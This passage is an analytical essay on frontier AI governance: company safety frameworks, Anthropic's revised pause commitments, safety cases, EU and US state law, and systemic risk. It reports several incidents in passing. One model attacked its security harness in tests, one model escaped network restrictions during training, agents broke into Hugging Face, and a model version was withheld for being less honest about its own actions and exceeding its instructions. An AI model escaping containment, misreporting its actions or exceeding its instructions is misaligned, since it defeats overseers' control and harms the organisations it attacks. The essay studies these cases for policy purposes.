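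Liability creates the hardest conflict, because a developer that expects prosecution has a reason to search less carefully for incidents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email, and the government then considered whether the company had broken the law. US law lessens this problem in aviation by barring NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts remain available to both sides.

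Giving a whole company the protection that pilots get for reporting their mistakes would go too far. NASA's system protects individuals who made honest mistakes, and it excludes accidents. Blanket protection for AI developers could leave victims such as Hugging Face to pay for the damage. Lawmakers could instead protect employees who report near misses and reduce penalties for companies that notify victims promptly, without limiting victims' claims for compensation.

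## Rules for the developers of large AI models

Since 2023, several AI developers have tried to find dangerous abilities in their models before releasing them, and have written policies on what to do when they find one. The policies were voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### A safety framework as a control loop

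Under a company safety framework, the developer measures what a model can do and compares the result with a threshold it chose in advance. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or limits the release. It then tests the safeguards and decides whether to continue.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the company will not release one without sufficient safeguards. A Critical model could open new routes, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

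GPT-6 Astra was the first model to go through the whole loop at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
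- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

Measuring Astra's abilities was harder than the framework implies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. A perfect score does not show how much more a model can do, and Astra might have seen the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra used two other flaws that nobody had reported. When experts had it attack a hardened browser, it found a way to run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September, OpenAI classed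 Astra as Critical.

### What the safeguards for Astra achieved

OpenAI had to prevent people from using Astra for attacks and prevent Astra from attacking anything without being asked. To reduce misuse, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests, compared with 41 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker with five independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

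Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security system instead of solving a hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI designed the tests around the Hugging Face breach, so they are weaker evidence about situations that nobody thought to simulate.

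OpenAI released Astra in September but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), monitoring an activity increases the computing power it uses by an estimated 20 per cent. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August.

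Good results for one version do not carry over to the next. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra later in September because it was less honest about its own actions and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Earlier in the year, however, staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the tests before internal release had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access.

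OpenAI chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests, judged whether the safeguards were good enough, and bore any losses from delay. A company in that position can act quickly, as OpenAI did in August, but it also has a constant incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later found that all the company policies it compared had conditions for halting development. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

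Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

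The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, for which its working test is the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
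- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. A pause would be most damaging to Anthropic in that situation, and the public might most want one then. Anthropic also expects to often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

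In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

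It has since used that freedom. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The delay weakens the prediction that Anthropic would never again let safety interfere with business. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't rely on a pause that Anthropic hasn't promised, and much of the original commitment's value was that competitors could rely on it. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

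### Safety cases before training continues

On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got past network restrictions through a badly configured service and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-backed argument that California requires for driverless taxis.

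The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposed argument in which the developer would show three main things: that training does not reward cheating, that the model cannot get out of its test environment, and that live monitoring would catch dangerous actions. The developer would also keep records that neither staff nor models could alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers could each veto a run, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

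In June, on-call staff received an alert and let the test continue. The automatic pause would address this failure only if "acknowledging" an alert meant more than clicking on it. The vetoes are useful because one worried manager could stop a run, but all the managers would work for the same company and might share the same mistaken belief about its test environment.

Safety cases are also hard to write for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment. During training, the system keeps changing and the finished model does not yet exist, so the developer would have to argue from earlier versions and redo the argument during the run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult because new abilities can emerge at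 each stage.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before staff could use a research model and another before its public release. The company now trains its leading models without live internet access. Its new control room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Detection probably takes much longer, since the company's target in August was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern.

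### What European law requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it. It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it from theft. An open licence does not exempt them (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

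The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet the duties. A developer that signs its safety chapter assesses four named dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and looks for others. It decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and does not proceed if the risk is higher. When it releases the model, it gives the EU's AI Office a report on the assessment. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. The list of dangers is broader than the one in OpenAI's framework, which leaves persuasion to the company's other policies.

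*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases. A recall would work for a model that runs on its developer's computers but would do little about one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

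Enforcement has so far consisted of questions to companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' answers.

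A legal dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing could decide how much those investigations achieve. Some lawyers believe it covers only models already on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the rules would apply to a developer only after its containment had failed, so the Act could not have required better containment beforehand.

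### What the American states add

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

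New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Systemic risks, before and after release | Catastrophic risks, by methods the company publishes | Much as in California |
| **Safeguards** | Enough to make the risk acceptable | Those in the company's own framework | Much as in California |
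| **Outside audit** | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose how it uses outsiders | Much as in California |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined at most $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue, for a single violation in California. The European maximum would be $600 million. Bad publicity may matter more to such a company than the Californian fine.

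California can punish a developer for ignoring its own framework or lying about it. But the developer writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February would therefore be legal. The law still makes such changes public and prohibits a company from following a looser policy than the one it publishes.

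In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It covers the company's released models, and also internal use in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates against workers or applicants on protected grounds. The employer is responsible regardless of who developed the model or how much computing power went into it. The rule therefore covers harm from models too small to reach the thresholds in California or the EU.

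### A survey of 27 measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Risto Uuk and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey on 27 measures drawn from published research. The 76 respondents had expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce risk and was technically feasible, and chose the combination they preferred.

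Three measures had the most support among the experts surveyed: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four areas of risk the survey covered, and more than 40 per cent included each in their preferred combination. The European code includes some version of all three.

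The survey's 76 respondents were not a random sample of experts. Even if they had been, a result of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. If respondents had been divided evenly between the four areas, the margin within each would be about 22 points. The survey can therefore distinguish popular measures from unpopular ones, but small differences in rank mean little.

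Expert agreement is also not evidence that a measure works. Nobody compared the harm from audited models with the harm from unaudited ones. In the Irregular incidents of 2026, outside tests before release, one of the most popular kinds of measure, let models into real companies' systems. The tests might still have prevented more harm than they caused, but a survey cannot show whether they did. Its results are more useful for choosing which measures to try and study first.

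### Harm that builds up across many models

Most of these rules apply to each model or developer separately. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious crisis, and fifty developers each release a model that adds 0.2 points. All of them comply, but the combined chance of a crisis is 9.5 per cent a year if the risks are independent. If the harms make one another worse, the chance is higher.

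In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, first published in 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive account, the cause is one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. In the accumulative account, smaller, interacting harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived. For instance, AI-generated manipulation might reduce trust in elections and news while surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption strain institutions further. A cyberattack that a healthier society could handle might then cause a lasting collapse.

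If she is right, a search for one dangerous model could find nothing while the danger grew. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of trust is hard to measure and seems reversible at each step, so it is unlikely to meet these criteria until late.

Sceptics can answer that societies also adapt. People have learned to distrust spam, and governments have rebuilt institutions after wars and depressions. Kasirzadeh's account gives no threshold at which recovery becomes impossible, so it is difficult to test, and almost any social problem involving AI could count as contributing to catastrophe. This is a serious weakness in a prediction of existential catastrophe, but less serious for her narrower claim that regulators should look at how harms interact,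 because those harms can be worth preventing even if civilisation would survive them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to competitors that replace theirs. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states depend little on theirs. Wealth from AI can then shape politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. A whole society could drift in this way without any AI disobeying anyone or any single decision looking unreasonable.

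One reply is that well-behaved AI would warn people about this process and help them resist it. Citizens could vote to share the profits, own part of the companies or reserve certain decisions for people. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, so a government that does not depend on its citizens' labour need not ignore them, though Norway had strong institutions before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that, even with obedient AI, competition would put pressure on any company or country that kept people in charge, because it would fall behind.

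This argument is a projection that depends on AI replacing human labour far more completely than it has so far, and there is little evidence yet that AI has made governments less responsive. Some of the quantities involved are still worth measuring, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages and the share of public decisions that people could still make without AI, though a rule for one developer would not cover either.

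### Testing a whole system, as in finance

Financial supervisors faced a similar problem after the 2008 crisis, when banks that had seemed sound individually failed together. They still examine individual institutions, but now also test groups of them against the same shock.

In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same imaginary ten-day market shock. It asked each firm what it would do, worked out how their actions would combine, and then asked again. Some funds planned to raise cash by borrowing from banks against government bonds, but the banks planned to lend less than the funds expected. Each plan looked reasonable by itself, and nobody could have found the conflict by examining one firm.

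A regulator could similarly ask hospitals, power companies and banks what they would do if a leading AI model were unavailable for three days, then compare their answers. If most of them planned to switch to the same second supplier, the regulator could ask whether that supplier had the capacity to serve them all.

Financial supervisors also oversee some of the financial industry's suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025, and in November 2025 European authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers under it, including the largest cloud companies. They select suppliers mainly by how much the financial sector depends on them and how hard they would be to replace. The AI Act instead starts from a model's capabilities. A less capable model used in thousands of products might escape the AI Act's stricter duties, even if its developer deserves attention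 as a critical supplier.

The comparison with finance has limits. A stress test can add up losses in money and compare them with a bank's capital, but there is no common unit for measuring a power cut, a biased decision and a loss of public trust. Financial supervisors also have records of many past crises and of who owes what to whom, whereas nobody has an equivalent map of which services rely on which AI model. During a panic, a central bank can lend to sound banks, but a regulator can provide hospitals with a working model only if somebody has prepared one in advance.

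Financial stress tests also miss dangers. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's main stress scenario in 2022 assumed low interest rates, and the bank was not yet due to take the test. A system-wide test covers more connections than a test of one firm, but its designers still have to choose the right shock.

### Rules that come too late and rules that last too long

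The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Negotiators added the rules and agreed on the law in December 2023. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. During the last year of that period, OpenAI's cyber classifications moved from High to Critical in about seven months.

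Regulation, like any other control, has to work before the harm occurs. Governments can react faster or slow the process they are trying to control. Amodei proposed slowing it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build its successor. If each generation would otherwise take 60 days, adding a 90-day wait to each would stretch five generations from 300 days to 750.

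The extra time would help only if somebody used it to test the model and could act on the results. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, independent evaluators inside companies and government power to block unsafe models. A regulator would have to determine whether a model had "helped", which may be difficult when AI already writes much of a developer's code. Some critics consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

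OpenAI responded within hours with its own proposal for shared limits on capability, which companies could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

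The opposite worry is that a fixed rule will stay in force after the method it requires is out of date. Anthropic's first policy called for a full set of tests every three months. The company later found that this deadline led staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, and changed the interval to six months. If the deadline had been in a law, changing it might have taken years. A law that named ExploitBench as the test for dangerous cyber ability would now require a test on which Astra has achieved a perfect score. Fixed rules can also add costs without improving safety, particularly for small developers, although California's revenue threshold exempts them from most of the state's requirements.

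Anthropic now considers lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models and prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets developers use better methods, but it also makes it easier for them to justify what they already wanted to do. Anthropic also warns that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good assessment.

Lawmakers can specify who must assess a model and by when, who checks the assessment, and who may stop a release, while leaving a separate body to revise the tests every few months. The EU has partly done this by pairing the AI Act with a code of practice. In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The companies have the expertise to keep the tests current, but they would be writing tests that their own models have to pass.
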